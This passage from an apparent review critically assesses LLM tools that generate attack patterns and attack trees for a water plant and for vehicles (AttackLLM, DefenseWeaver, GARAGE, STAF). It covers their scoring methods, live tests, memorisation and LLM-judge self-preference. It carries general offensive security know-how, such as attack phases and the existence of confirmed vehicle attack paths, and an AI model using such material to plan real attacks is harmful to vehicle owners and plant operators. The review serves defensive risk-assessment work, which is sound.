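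AttackLLM's patterns are easier to review because each comes with a target and an expected effect in plain words. An engineer could read all 159 in a day, whereas reading 117,960 combinations of device states is impractical.

### What happened when researchers ran the patterns

Only Umer and colleagues tested generated patterns on SWaT itself. They ran 24 of them for two to seven minutes each. Nineteen disturbed the plant, and two had no visible effect, though a longer run might have changed that. The other three, or 12.5%, described what the plant was already doing in normal operation. Only 2.56% of the generated patterns had appeared in the 2015 recordings of normal operation. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that checking against recordings misses some patterns that are normal behaviour.

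A success rate of 19 in 24 is about 79%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The result may also not apply to the whole collection. The researchers describe the selection as random but also chose it for variety, and 23 of the 24 patterns had six conditions or fewer. The most common patterns in the collection involve about eight devices, so the live test provides little evidence about them.

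Umer and colleagues recall that some of the attacks that experts designed by hand also missed their intended effect or had no effect at all, even though they knew the plant well. The experts had to revise and retry their attacks, which is one reason they ended up with only 36. Language models that have only read about the plant are unlikely to do better on the first attempt.

False patterns distort the test of a detector. If AttackLLM's 120 patterns failed as often as the mined ones, 25 of them would leave the plant undisturbed or describe normal operation. A perfect detector, which raises an alarm only when something is wrong, would then catch 95 of the 120 and score 79%. A worse detector that also raises alarms during normal operation could score higher. Near-duplicates also distort the test, because a detector that recognises one common kind of attack gets credit for it many times.

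## DefenseWeaver and attack trees for vehicle components

DefenseWeaver writes attack trees for single vehicle components and rates the risk of each threat. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, presented it in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* at the security conference NDSS in February 2026. They tested some of its output on four real cars together with the manufacturers, whereas Ahmed did not run AttackLLM's patterns on the water plant. The car maker Xiaomi Auto and the supplier United Automotive Electronic Systems (UAES) already use DefenseWeaver, which is rare for a research system in this field.

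### The rules for car makers

Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) follows ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle security from 2021. The security team describes the component and its connections, then lists the assets worth protecting, such as a control unit or sensitive data. Next it writes *threat scenarios*, short statements of what an attacker might achieve. For each scenario, the team identifies the attack paths, often as an attack tree, and rates how feasible the attack is and how bad the result would be. These two ratings give a risk level, and the company decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. According to SAE International's *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021), the standard does not prescribe any specific technology, so teams can use a language model.

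UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires an authority to refuse approval of a new type of vehicle unless the manufacturer has carried out an "exhaustive risk assessment". The assessment must cover the vehicle's individual elements, their interactions and their links to outside systems. The manufacturer must also keep it current, test the security measures before approval and report to the authority at least once a year. The authority also tests a vehicle itself, using a sample that concentrates on the risks the assessment rates as high.

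The regulation mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know. But *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, explains that the regulation's requirements map closely onto the standard. According to the guide, the regulation has applied in the EU to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024.

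Only vehicle manufacturers can get this approval, so they pass the requirements on to their suppliers. That may change, because a new UN sub-group will develop approvals for single components, according to a May 2026 status report on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that follows vehicle regulation. Suppliers would then have to defend their own risk assessments.

### Why a component is harder than a whole car

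A vehicle-level analysis assumes that the attacker cannot access the internals of the components. Its diagram might show the entertainment system, the gateway that passes messages between the car's networks, and the door control unit, connected by lines. Two car models can have the same diagram.

A component-level analysis (the team calls it "function-level") also looks at the chips, software versions, internal connections and the ports engineers use for testing. Two cars with the same drawing can differ in these details and so face quite different attacks. The number of possible attacks grows quickly with this detail, and a software update can change the results. In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues estimate that a team needs two to five weeks for one TARA report and spends most of this time on attack paths.

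Earlier tools for cars were built on MulVAL, a rule-based analyser from 2005. Rules that distinguish every chip and software version would take a great deal of work to write and keep up to date. DefenseWeaver replaces the rule library with knowledge a language model learned in training.

### How the model roles divide the work

The user supplies a description of the component and a threat scenario. The description is written in OpenXSAM++, a machine-readable format that the team extended from an existing one for exchanging vehicle security data. It lists the hardware, software, interfaces and connections of each part. The threat scenario includes the attacker's goal and the places where the attack starts and ends.

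An ordinary program removes the parts irrelevant to the scenario and divides the rest into small pieces. Each piece contains one part, its direct connections and one local goal for the attacker. In the greenhouse, the controller and its links to the office computer and the boiler would be one piece. Yang and colleagues chose small pieces because irrelevant detail in a long description makes a language model's analysis worse.

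Three roles, all based on ChatGPT-4, do the remaining work. The *constructor* drafts a partial attack tree for each piece. It identifies where the piece is open to attack, then what an attacker would want from it in this scenario. Finally, it writes the attack steps and marks whether they are alternatives or must be carried out together.

The *assembler* joins the partial trees into one. Because the constructor receives only one piece at a time, the end of one partial tree may not fit the start of the next, in which case the assembler can request a new draft. It also removes steps that the user has ruled out, such as physically destroying a part. The *assessor* then rates feasibility and impact.

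The assembler's check is useful for consistency, but it is weak evidence that a step would work, because the assembler uses the same underlying model as the constructor. Yang and colleagues did not compare the three roles with a single prompt, so it is unclear how much dividing the work among them helps.

People still have to write the threat scenarios, of which there may be hundreds. Yang and colleagues propose generating them from STRIDE in the future, but for now DefenseWeaver cannot find a threat if nobody has thought of the attacker's goal. It also needs a detailed and accurate description, so it suits a manufacturer with complete design files and would be of little use in the poorly documented plants that ASTRAL targets. Yang and colleagues do not discuss how to keep the design files confidential.

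### The arithmetic of feasibility

The assessor scores every step of a tree on five dimensions from the standard: the time, expertise, knowledge of the component, window of opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. A low score means the step is easy. In this invented tree, an attacker can reach the goal by path 1, which needs steps A and B, or by path 2, which needs steps C and D.

| | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total |
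|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Step B | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| **Path 1** | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | **18** |
| Step C | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Step D | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| **Path 2** | 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 | **14** |

In each column, the hardest step sets the path's score, because someone who can manage that step can manage the others. For the time column of path 1, this gives max(1, 4) = 4. Path 1 has a higher total than either of its steps because step B needs the most time and expertise while step A needs the equipment. The easiest path then sets the score of the whole tree, since an attacker needs only one way in:

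tree = min(18, 14) = 14

Taking the maximum makes sense for expertise and equipment but less sense for time, because ten one-month steps take ten months and the rule counts only one. Long paths therefore look easier than they are, though this errs on the side of caution. By contrast, when Miranda and colleagues multiplied probabilities along a path, every extra step lowered the risk.

Taking the minimum means that a single path determines the result. If the constructor invents an easy path that does not exist in the car, the whole scenario looks easy, though testers would probably notice when they try the path. If the constructor overlooks an easy path, the scenario looks safer than it is, and the output contains no sign of the mistake.

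The assessor also rates the impact of each scenario on safety, finances, operation and privacy. A table turns feasibility and impact into a risk level from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues give an example with 101 scenarios for one simplified vehicle network:

| Feasibility | Serious impact | Major impact | Moderate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Level 5: 2 scenarios | Level 4: 14 | Level 3: 2 |
| Medium | Level 4: 4 | Level 3: 6 | Level 2: 17 |
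| Low | Level 3: 9 | Level 2: 6 | Level 2: 1 |
| Very low | Level 2: 7 | Level 1: 9 | Level 1: 24 |

Yang and colleagues say that testers should check scenarios at level 3 or above, which would be 37 of the 101. On the four cars, however, they tested only paths with a feasibility rating of medium or higher. In the example, this rule would leave out the nine scenarios with low feasibility and serious impact.

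If a scenario's rating is too low, the company's own testers skip it, and the approval authority may skip it too because it concentrates its sample on high risks.

### Why only the rating role uses retrieval

Yang and colleagues found that retrieval could make the drafts worse. The constructor sometimes received examples from other platforms and then included steps specific to one operating system in its analysis of another. The forestry assistant had similar trouble with material about railways. Yang's team therefore fine-tuned the constructor on over 1,000 partial trees from 116 threat scenarios that experts had vetted, using *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which changes only a small part of a model.

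Scoring rules vary between regions, companies and products, so the assessor uses retrieval to see how experts or the company itself scored similar steps. When the company changes a score, the new score is available immediately, without any training. The library started with about 5,000 scores. It grows as users' projects pass external audits and someone confirms the results, although a mistake the auditors miss will influence later scores.

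This division is sensible, but the team gives no figures for how much retrieval harmed the drafts or how much fine-tuning improved them. It also does not explain how it applied LoRA to ChatGPT-4, whose internals OpenAI does not release.

The team also gives conflicting accounts of how DefenseWeaver is updated. In one place, users' corrections refine the constructor, and in another, the fine-tuning happens once and the result "remains static thereafter". If the second is right, the constructor cannot learn about new kinds of attack unless the system description mentions them, although the team wants DefenseWeaver to keep up with evolving threats.

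### Eleven paths in four cars

For the main test, the manufacturers provided detailed models of four components in four cars. Two were body control modules, which operate functions such as the door locks, and the others were a cockpit controller and a keyless entry system. The team wrote one threat scenario for each component, generated the trees and then carried out penetration tests, in which security specialists attack a system with the owner's permission.

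Yang and colleagues report that the tests on the four cars confirmed 11 attack paths, and that the manufacturers or suppliers were told about all of them and have since fixed the problems. They do not name the car makers. No study described so far has better evidence that a language model's output led someone to a real weakness.

The extra detail led DefenseWeaver to propose different steps for the body control modules of two cars that had the same layout and threat scenario but different software and hardware. The team argues that rule-based tools would treat the two cars alike, though it did not run one on them. A lookup like SMSI's could have found the different software versions, but it could not have combined them with the hardware into a chain of steps.

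The biggest gap is that the DefenseWeaver team doesn't say how many paths it tried. Eleven successes in 12 attempts would be excellent, while 11 in 200 would mean the testers had spent most of their time on paths that failed. Umer and colleagues reported that number for their mined patterns. The DefenseWeaver team also tested no path rated below medium, so the results can't show whether the low ratings were right.

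"Confirmed" is also weaker than it sounds. In the first version of the paper, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the 11 paths one by one, and in two of them a protection built into the component stopped the testers. The paper also warns that a tree is a high-level guide and may not match the path the testers found. Part of the credit therefore belongs to the testers. To measure how much the trees contributed, a second group of testers would have had to examine the same cars without them.

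It is also unclear how much the four cars differed from the 116 scenarios used for the fine-tuning and the ratings. Researchers tested GARAGE, another system for vehicles, on cars missing from its knowledge base, but Yang and colleagues do not describe separating their test cars from the 116 scenarios in this way.

### Drones and ships

The team also applied DefenseWeaver to a drone and to a ship's electronic chart system, which displays maps and plans routes. They ran no live tests on these systems but compared the results with weaknesses that other researchers had published. DefenseWeaver reproduced all four of these weaknesses, two for each system.

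Yang and colleagues contradict themselves on whether DefenseWeaver found any other attack paths on the drone and the ship. In their ethics statement, they write that it identified no additional paths, so they had nothing to disclose. In the case studies, they list one more path for each system, both already known from other publications. Either way, DefenseWeaver found nothing new on either system, although they credit it in the conclusion with "revealing new attack surfaces".

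Reproducing known results is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the ship studies date from 2019 and ChatGPT-4 may have seen them during training. The team also based its system descriptions partly on those studies and chose the scenarios knowing what other researchers had found. The case studies still show that the format and the three roles work for machines other than cars without changes to the program.

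### Seven experts and their marks

Seven human experts from China and Germany took part in the comparison. Two worked for car makers, three for suppliers and two for agencies that assess TARAs, and they had between three and 12 years of experience in security. Each drew six attack trees, one for each of the four car components, one for the drone and one for the ship's chart system.

The same seven people then marked the trees from 1 to 4 on five criteria. All seven marked DefenseWeaver's trees, while the other six marked each expert's tree. The reviewers did not know that a language model was involved. The team lightly reworded the model's trees to hide their origin and waited at least four weeks between the drawing and the marking. (The 2025 version reports the same marks but mentions none of these precautions.)

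| Criterion | Experts | DefenseWeaver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1.33 | 2.73 | +105% |
| Configuration alignment | 2.58 | 3.71 | +43.68% |
| Level of detail | 2.74 | 3.88 | +41.46% |
| Logical rationality | 3.43 | 3.62 | +5.79% |
| Non-redundancy | 3.70 | 3.67 | −0.90% |

The 105% increase in novelty sounds larger than the difference in marks behind it. A mark of 1 means that the tree contains no new attack methods, and a 3 means that it contains two or three unexpected ones. So the experts' trees usually contained almost no unexpected methods, and DefenseWeaver's contained about two. The percentage also depends on the scale starting at 1. If the scale ran from 0 to 3 instead, with each mark one point lower, the increase would be over 400%.

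Some of the scoring criteria suit a language model. Configuration alignment depends largely on how much of the system description the tree uses, and a tree that uses about 80% of it scores 4. DefenseWeaver works through the description piece by piece, whereas a person tends to concentrate on what looks important. A top mark for detail requires a concrete example for each technique, which a model can easily add. Broad coverage and concrete examples are useful in a report, but they don't show that an attack would work.

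Logical rationality comes closest to that, and the two sides were nearly equal on it. This criterion includes whether the feasibility and impact ratings are reasonable, but the team did not report the ratings separately.

Some experts mistakenly included components that the system did not have, and some treated the two body control modules too much alike. They were working quickly on systems they didn't know, averaging 36 minutes per tree. DefenseWeaver took 0.43 minutes, or 98.8% less. That figure excludes the time needed to prepare the structured description and check the tree afterwards, which may be most of the work.

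Yang and colleagues say that DefenseWeaver matched or beat the experts on every criterion in all six cases, but in their table it scored lower than the experts on non-redundancy in three of them.

The averages for the four cars do not fit seven reviewers either. Seven whole-number marks can average 3.43 or 3.57 but not 3.40 or 3.60, and the table has many averages like the last two. They would fit a panel of five, with each expert's tree marked by the other four, but the team mentions no smaller panel. The table therefore can't come from the procedure the team describes, although the lead in novelty, detail and alignment is large enough to remain after a correction.

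### Use in companies, and from trees to tests

The team reports that in three months of company use, DefenseWeaver generated over 8,200 attack trees, or roughly 90 a day, and consumed around 300 million tokens (short pieces of text). The security manager at UAES calls the system "indispensable for our operations" and credits it with helping the company comply with the UN regulation. Comments from satisfied customers are weak evidence of quality, but they suggest that engineers find the trees useful.

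The number of trees does not show how many the engineers corrected or threw away. The team could probably find out, because users can edit the trees in the web application and the system collects their corrections. Those figures would be better evidence of everyday quality than the panel of seven. *LLM-Assisted TARA*, a study at the University of Gothenburg, describes reviewing finished assessments as time-consuming, and faster drafting adds to that work.

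Outsiders cannot easily check DefenseWeaver. It is part of commercial products, so Yang and colleagues cannot publish the full source code. They promise a community version of the web application and the database of expert reports, which would let others try the method but not repeat the tests on the four cars.

Penetration testers could not test 90 new attack trees a day. *STAF* (Khule, Marksteiner and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn attack trees into test scripts. It retrieves material on vehicle security, writes the scripts and has an LLM judge review them for up to four rounds. With GPT-4.1, the scripts averaged 9.11 out of 10, compared with 7.17 for the same model without STAF, but each average covers only three scripts. With DeepSeek-V3, none of the STAF scripts ran, because the model left placeholders in the code. Attack trees lack technical details about the car, so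 people still had to edit the scripts by hand.

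## GARAGE and attack graphs for unfamiliar vehicles

GARAGE writes a first draft of an attack graph for a TARA from a description of a whole car and a library of public reports about other cars, whereas DefenseWeaver needs a manufacturer's detailed files on a single component. Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) used GARAGE to study how much of this work a language model can do when the library holds nothing about the car in question. The team, from Korea University, Samsung Electronics and South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, concludes that models can sketch the general course of an attack, but an expert is needed for the details particular to one car. It calls the line between the two the "automation boundary".

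### The library and the two kinds of retrieval

The team collected 164 reports of vehicle security incidents, including blog posts, conference slides and video transcripts, and kept the 140 that were still online and detailed enough. To find software flaws, it took the names of open-source programs from the licence notices of Volkswagen, Kia and the supplier Hyundai Mobis, and searched the CVE records for them, which gave 12,786 CVEs. A match means that some car contains the program, but does not show that anyone could reach the flaw.

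Four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2) each read this material separately and extracted facts of fixed kinds, such as "this component contains this vulnerability". GARAGE stores the facts in a *knowledge graph*, a network in which each fact links two items. It also stores short summaries that the models wrote from the facts, and searches these summaries by similarity of meaning.

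For the greenhouse, the graph might record that the controller contains a network module and that the module has a known flaw. The text search might find a report of a break-in at a dairy with a similar layout. In GARAGE, the graph search starts from the parts named in the car's description and follows at most two links. The text search phrases its queries using the Automotive Threat Matrix, the car industry's counterpart to ATT&CK, and keeps the ten best texts. The model then receives the results of both searches along with the car's description.

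If the two disagree, GARAGE treats a recorded flaw as present unless a text about that exact make, model and year contradicts it. Miranda and colleagues' decision to ignore installed patches is similarly cautious. The test could not show how well the exception works, because the team had removed the cars' names.

### Four well-known cars

The test used attacks that security researchers had carried out on a Jeep Cherokee, a Mercedes-Benz, a Nissan Leaf and a BMW i3. Three experts independently reconstructed each attack from the published accounts and settled their differences by discussion. Their versions served as the reference answers.

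For each car, the team ran a *leave-one-out* test, removing that car's incident from the library and keeping the other three. It also took the make and model out of the question and filtered out search results that contained telltale names. Each of eight models then wrote ten graphs per car, 320 in all.

The descriptions of the cars are a weak point. The team pieced them together from public technical reports because manufacturers rarely publish a car's full architecture. Reports on a hacked car focus on the parts that mattered for the hack, so a description based on them may hint at the answer.

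### Feasibility and knowledge

An LLM judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, compared each graph with the reference and gave it two scores. The *feasibility* score treats the attack as a chain. It awards up to 60 points for completeness and up to 30 for plausible transitions between steps, and deducts up to 20 for physical or logical impossibilities. Once a step is broken, every later step counts as failed. If steps 1 and 2 of an eight-step chain are valid and step 3 is broken, then

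chain completeness = 2/8 × 60 = 15 points

however good steps 4 to 8 are. If the judge also accepts the one transition between the two valid steps and rejects the next, the graph gains 1/7 × 30 = 4.3 points, for a total of about 19.

The *knowledge* score credits each step separately. If only step 3 is wrong, the same graph earns 7/8 × 50 = 43.8 points for its steps and 5/7 × 30 = 21.4 for the connections between them. A third part, for precision, starts at 10 points, rising for accurate details and falling for invented ones. If it stays at 10, the total is about 75. Both scores are defensible, because an intruder has to complete every step, while an analyst reading the graph can correct a wrong one.

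Pi and colleagues report feasibility out of 100, but the parts of the scale add up to 90 at most, and the highest score they show for any graph is 88.5. They also treat the gap between a model's knowledge and feasibility scores as a sign of how well it can connect what it knows. The gap is 3.4 to 6.1 points for the four best models and 7.6 to 13.1 for the others. But a graph that gets nothing right and invents nothing would score 10 for knowledge and 0 for feasibility, so a weak model shows a wide gap regardless of how well it reasons.

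More seriously, at least one published score contradicts the published scoring rule. In the ten graphs that GPT-5.2 wrote for the Jeep, the first step was broken seven times and the second step nine times. Under the rule, seven of the graphs score zero and two score at most 12. Even with a perfect tenth graph, the average could not exceed about 11, yet the paper reports 40.6. Dropping the rule would not explain the difference, because the average would still be at most 38.6 given the verdicts on the steps. The judge may have awarded totals without applying the formula, but Pi and colleagues do not comment on the mismatch. Small differences between feasibility scores therefore deserve little weight.

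### Where the scores were high and low

| Model | Feasibility | Knowledge | Price per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 64.8 | 70.5 | $0.093 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 56.3 | 62.4 | $0.009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.9 | 59.3 | $0.066 |
| Qwen3-coder | 48.3 | 52.1 | $0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.0 | 54.5 | $0.001 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41.1 | 48.7 | $0.002 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34.9 | 48.0 | $0.001 |
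| GPT-OSS-20B | 29.8 | 40.9 | $0.001 |

The three proprietary models at the top averaged 59.0 for feasibility, and the five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, averaged 39.2. A company that wants to keep its designs in-house would have to choose an open-weight model. The differences in price between models are small compared with the cost of an expert's time to check the result.

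The cars differed as much as the models did:

| Car | Match with the knowledge base | Average feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i3 | 88.8% | 66.4 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 53.4% | 47.1 |
| Jeep Cherokee | 38.8% | 33.9 |
| Nissan Leaf | 35.4% | 39.2 |

Pi and colleagues take this as their main evidence that GARAGE did well where the library covers the kind of attack in the reference, and badly where the reference depends on details found in only one car. But the match rate is the share of reference steps that the judge considered matched, fully or in meaning, by the generated graphs, and it does not measure what the library covers. The same verdicts feed into the knowledge score, so the table compares two scores that one judge gave to the same graphs. Those scores would tend to rise and fall together whatever the library contained.

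The match rate also depends on how detailed the experts' references are. The BMW reference uses general terms that would fit many cars, while those for the Jeep and the Nissan name particular files and programs. A more detailed BMW reference would have lowered the BMW's score even if the models had written the same thing.

### Testing the automation boundary

The other evidence for the boundary comes from the phases of an attack. For each phase, the team counted how often the judge found the matching step valid or partly valid:

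| Phase | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Initial access (getting in) | 95% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining more rights) | 82.5% |
| Persistence (staying in) | 60% |
| Command and control (directing the attack from outside) | 32.5% |
| Execution (running the attacker's own code) | 15% |
| Effect on the vehicle | 98.8% |

The models did well at the two ends and poorly in between. Pi and colleagues give a plausible explanation. Cars are similar in how they connect to the outside world and how their controls work, but the software in between differs from one car to the next, so a model that has never seen that software cannot know its details.

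The high figures are less impressive than they look, though. The description given to the model lists the car's external connections, so it largely supplies the entry points. Every attack in the test ends with an effect on the vehicle, so a fixed sentence stating such an effect would cover the last phase almost every time. The team reports no such baseline.

The figures also do not reflect the rule about broken chains, because under that rule a graph with a broken middle could not have a valid end. A coverage of 98.8% therefore means that the graphs had the right kind of ending, whether or not the steps led there. The paper describes the percentages as averages over 320 runs, but all six match a whole number of runs out of 80, such as 12 of 80 for execution. Eight models with ten runs each give 80 runs per car, so some of these figures may come from a single car.

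Pi and colleagues say the limit holds regardless of how capable the model is, but their Jeep results only partly support this. At one difficult step in the middle, Claude was right in five of ten runs and Gemini in four, while the other six models never were. At another step, which depends on how the car's files are organised, no model got a fully valid verdict in any run, although Gemini's answer was partly valid seven times. Success at the first step varied with the model's strength, while failure at the second looks like a result of missing information. The models had only a text description, so the study shows that they cannot guess such details, but not whether they could work them out from the car's software.

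The conclusion still seems right in practice for a TARA. An analyst outside the manufacturer will seldom have more than such a description, and can expect a list of plausible scenarios with gaps in the technical steps. DefenseWeaver's paths were more specific because manufacturers supplied the details.

### What retrieval adds

Pi and colleagues repeated the whole experiment without the knowledge graph, without the text search, and without any retrieval. Average feasibility hardly changed:

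| Car | Both searches | Text only | Graph only | No retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW i3 | 66.4 | 64.4 | 71.5 | 70.6 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 47.1 | 46.2 | 46.7 | 41.6 |
| Jeep Cherokee | 33.9 | 40.1 | 33.2 | 38.6 |
| Nissan Leaf | 39.3 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 40.6 |
| All four | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.8 | 47.8 |

The full system had the lowest average, though by only 1.2 points, which could be chance. Retrieval seems to have helped with the Mercedes and hurt with the BMW and the Jeep. The models in the last column had no library and did just as well, so most of the knowledge the models used was already in them. This does not fit Pi and colleagues' inference that the quality of the library matters more than how it is searched. The study also does not demonstrate its main hypothesis, that GARAGE transfers knowledge from one car's incidents to another car.

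The paper gives no separate figures for each model, so its averages may hide a benefit for weaker ones. *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 691 questions about threat intelligence, which is information on attackers and their methods. Searches designed for each task helped weak models more than strong ones.

Their results also suggest when retrieval helps. Some questions gave an entry in one catalogue and asked for the corresponding entry in another. Models averaged about 4.5% on these without retrieval, about 65% with ordinary retrieval, and 97% with retrieval designed for the task. Other questions asked which ATT&CK techniques a passage of a report describes. Ordinary retrieval left the average on these unchanged at 0.54 and lowered GPT-5's score from 0.83 to 0.74, because the search returned similar-looking techniques and the model included them in its answer.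 Splitting the passage into single actions before searching raised GPT-5's score to 0.90. Writing an attack graph is closer to the second kind of task, since no catalogue contains the answer. DefenseWeaver's constructor had similar trouble when it received examples from other platforms.

Pi and colleagues therefore give a different reason for using retrieval, which is that the system can cite the documents it retrieves. Citations would help an auditor who checks a manufacturer's risk assessment and wants to know where each step comes from, but the team did not measure what share of steps have a genuine source and leaves that to future work.

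Of the 320 graphs written with retrieval, 76.9% contained at least one invented element, such as a CVE identifier that does not exist or a made-up protocol. The share ranged from 52.5% for GPT-5.2 to 95% for Qwen3-coder. The paper reports no such figure for graphs written without retrieval, so it is unclear whether retrieval reduced the inventions. A false CVE number in an audited document could do more harm than a missing reference, because it looks like evidence.

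Every graph starts with 10 points for precision, so the average score of 9.81 out of 20 only means that deductions slightly outweighed bonuses. Pi and colleagues therefore judge their system too harshly when they conclude from this score that about half of the elements cannot be traced to the retrieved material.

### Did the models remember the attacks?

The Jeep hack is among the best-known cases in car security. Matthews (2015), in *Jeep Hack*, reported that Fiat Chrysler would recall about 1.4 million vehicles because of it. The leave-one-out rule removes the case from GARAGE's library but not from a model's training text. The training text is the more important source, because the results without retrieval show that the library had little influence on the scores.

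Removing the car's name is the only protection against the other source, and studies in finance suggest it is weak. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) deleted company names, people, dates and share prices from news items before asking models for forecasts, then tested whether six models could still identify the company. All six identified it far more often than the preset limit allowed. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) summarises work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, who found that neither hiding names nor instructing a model to respect a cut-off date stopped it from recalling memorised figures. A list of a car's control units and networks could be just as recognisable, especially if it comes from the report on the hack.

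But recognising the subject does not always help. In the forecasting study, one model's predictions were about equally good with and without the names. Memory can make a large difference in other tasks. According to *BenchChecker* (2026), closed models scored much lower on bug-fixing once the researchers removed tasks the models had probably seen in training.

GARAGE's results give mixed evidence on whether the models were recalling known cases. In the first two steps for the Jeep, the reference requires a detail specific to that car. Gemini got both steps right in all ten runs and Claude in nine, while GPT-5.2 usually gave a generic answer. Gemini and Claude may have remembered the case or found the detail in the description. But the famous Jeep had the lowest average of the four cars, which would be surprising if the models were mostly reciting.

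The Nissan attack is a cleaner test of whether the models relied on memory, because it was made public after their stated knowledge cutoffs. Researchers presented it in April 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a cutoff of June 2024 for both GPT-OSS models, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gives August 2024 for Llama 4 Maverick. Stated cutoffs are only approximate. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about dated news events and found that GPT-OSS-120B's reliable knowledge ends around September 2023, which makes it even less likely that the model remembered the Nissan attack.

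Two of these models did better on the Nissan than on the Mercedes or the Jeep, whose attacks they could have read about. Llama scored 45.9 on the Nissan, 43.1 on the Mercedes and 20.6 on the Jeep, and GPT-OSS-20B scored 25.2, 21.2 and 17.6. All eight models did best on the BMW, which has the most general reference. Models evidently don't need memory of an attack to score in this range. The comparison is imperfect because the Nissan attack is a single chain, while the Mercedes attack has two branches, which was harder for the weaker models. It also doesn't show whether memory raised the three proprietary models above the rest.

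*Scalable Delphi* shows one way to separate the two explanations. In that study, models estimated how often various AI agents succeed at security tasks, and were then asked to state the results from memory, with no other information. The answers from memory were off by 13 to 19 percentage points, compared with about 5 in the main experiment, so recall alone could not explain the accuracy. Pi and colleagues ran no comparable test and did not ask the models which car they thought it was.

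### Claude as judge and contestant

Pi and colleagues call Claude 4.5 Sonnet an "independent" judge, but it was also one of the eight models compared, and it came first on both scores. They list this as a limitation. As precautions, they generated and judged the graphs in separate sessions and used the same criteria and output format for every model. They also point out that Claude scored Gemini's graphs for the Jeep above its own, at 64.0 points to 59.0.

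That last observation is weak evidence, because a judge can favour its own work and still place it second. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Every model, including two Qwen models whose answers almost never came first, ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The judges did not know who had written each answer, and telling them made little difference. Removing the scoring criteria did not weaken the effect.

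*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) explains why the comparison has to hold the answer fixed. Comparing how a judge treats its own family of models with how it treats others mostly measures how good those models are, and in the study's data the two were almost perfectly correlated (0.95). When the study instead compared how different judges treated the same candidate, all four families tested received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own judges.

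Publishing the scores that other judges gave Claude's graphs would help show whether Claude favoured its own work in GARAGE. GPT-5.2 and Gemini also marked 160 graphs, those for the Jeep and the BMW, but the paper reports only how well the judges' rankings agree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude's agreement with the other two was 0.74 to 0.77, and their agreement with each other was 0.82 to 0.84. Only 20 of the 160 graphs were Claude's, so it could have marked all 20 up by several points without much effect on these figures. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were also among the models being compared.

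The check also left out the Mercedes, so no other judge marked those graphs. The Mercedes mattered most because it was the only one of the four cars on which Claude came first, scoring 73.0 against 57.3 for Gemini and 51.8 for GPT-5.2.

Some evidence favours Claude. When Ansari and colleagues looked at points instead of rankings, the two Claude models in their study barely inflated their own scores, and GARAGE uses points. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet itself, measuring how often a judge wrongly passes its own failed work relative to the failed work of unrelated models. Claude showed no clear bias on following instructions or on medical conversations, but on program code it was 1.78 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. An attack graph in a strict machine-readable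 format may be more like code than conversation, but nobody has tested that. The study also found that a panel of judges from different companies reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

Answer length can also affect rankings. Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher. Claude wrote the longest graphs in GARAGE, averaging nearly 5,000 tokens. Gemini's were the second shortest, at under 1,900, but Gemini still came second for feasibility, so length alone cannot explain the rankings.

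Self-preference affects the models' ranking more than the overall findings, since it cannot explain why all eight struggled with the Jeep. A larger gap in the evaluation is that no person scored the generated graphs. The three experts wrote the references, but only language models judged whether a step was valid. The study by Ansari and colleagues has the same gap, because its review by physicians is still unfinished.

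### One run or ten

Pi and colleagues ran every test ten times, which few of the studies described so far did. They conclude that the results are reproducible because each model's average has a margin of error of about 5.9 points. That average is taken over 40 graphs, and its margin would shrink with more runs even if individual graphs varied widely. The margin also covers only these four cars, and the range from 33.9 to 66.4 suggests that a fifth could give quite different results.

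People who use GARAGE see individual graphs, which varied a great deal. Given the same car and input, Claude got the difficult middle step of the Jeep attack right in five of ten runs. According to the paper, feasibility scores tend to fall into two clusters, one high and one near zero, depending on whether an early step goes wrong. The paper treats this as a side effect of the scoring, but an analyst could still receive one of the failed graphs.

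Part of the variation was deliberate, because the team set the temperature to 1.0 to encourage variety, whereas ASTRAL used 0.1. Studies of other security tasks also find differences between runs. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) reports mostly narrow intervals when models extract facts from reports and wider ones when they have to generate information, with recall ranging from 0.19 to 0.25 in the worst case. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that no model gave consistent results in three identical runs, and recommends repeating such tasks.

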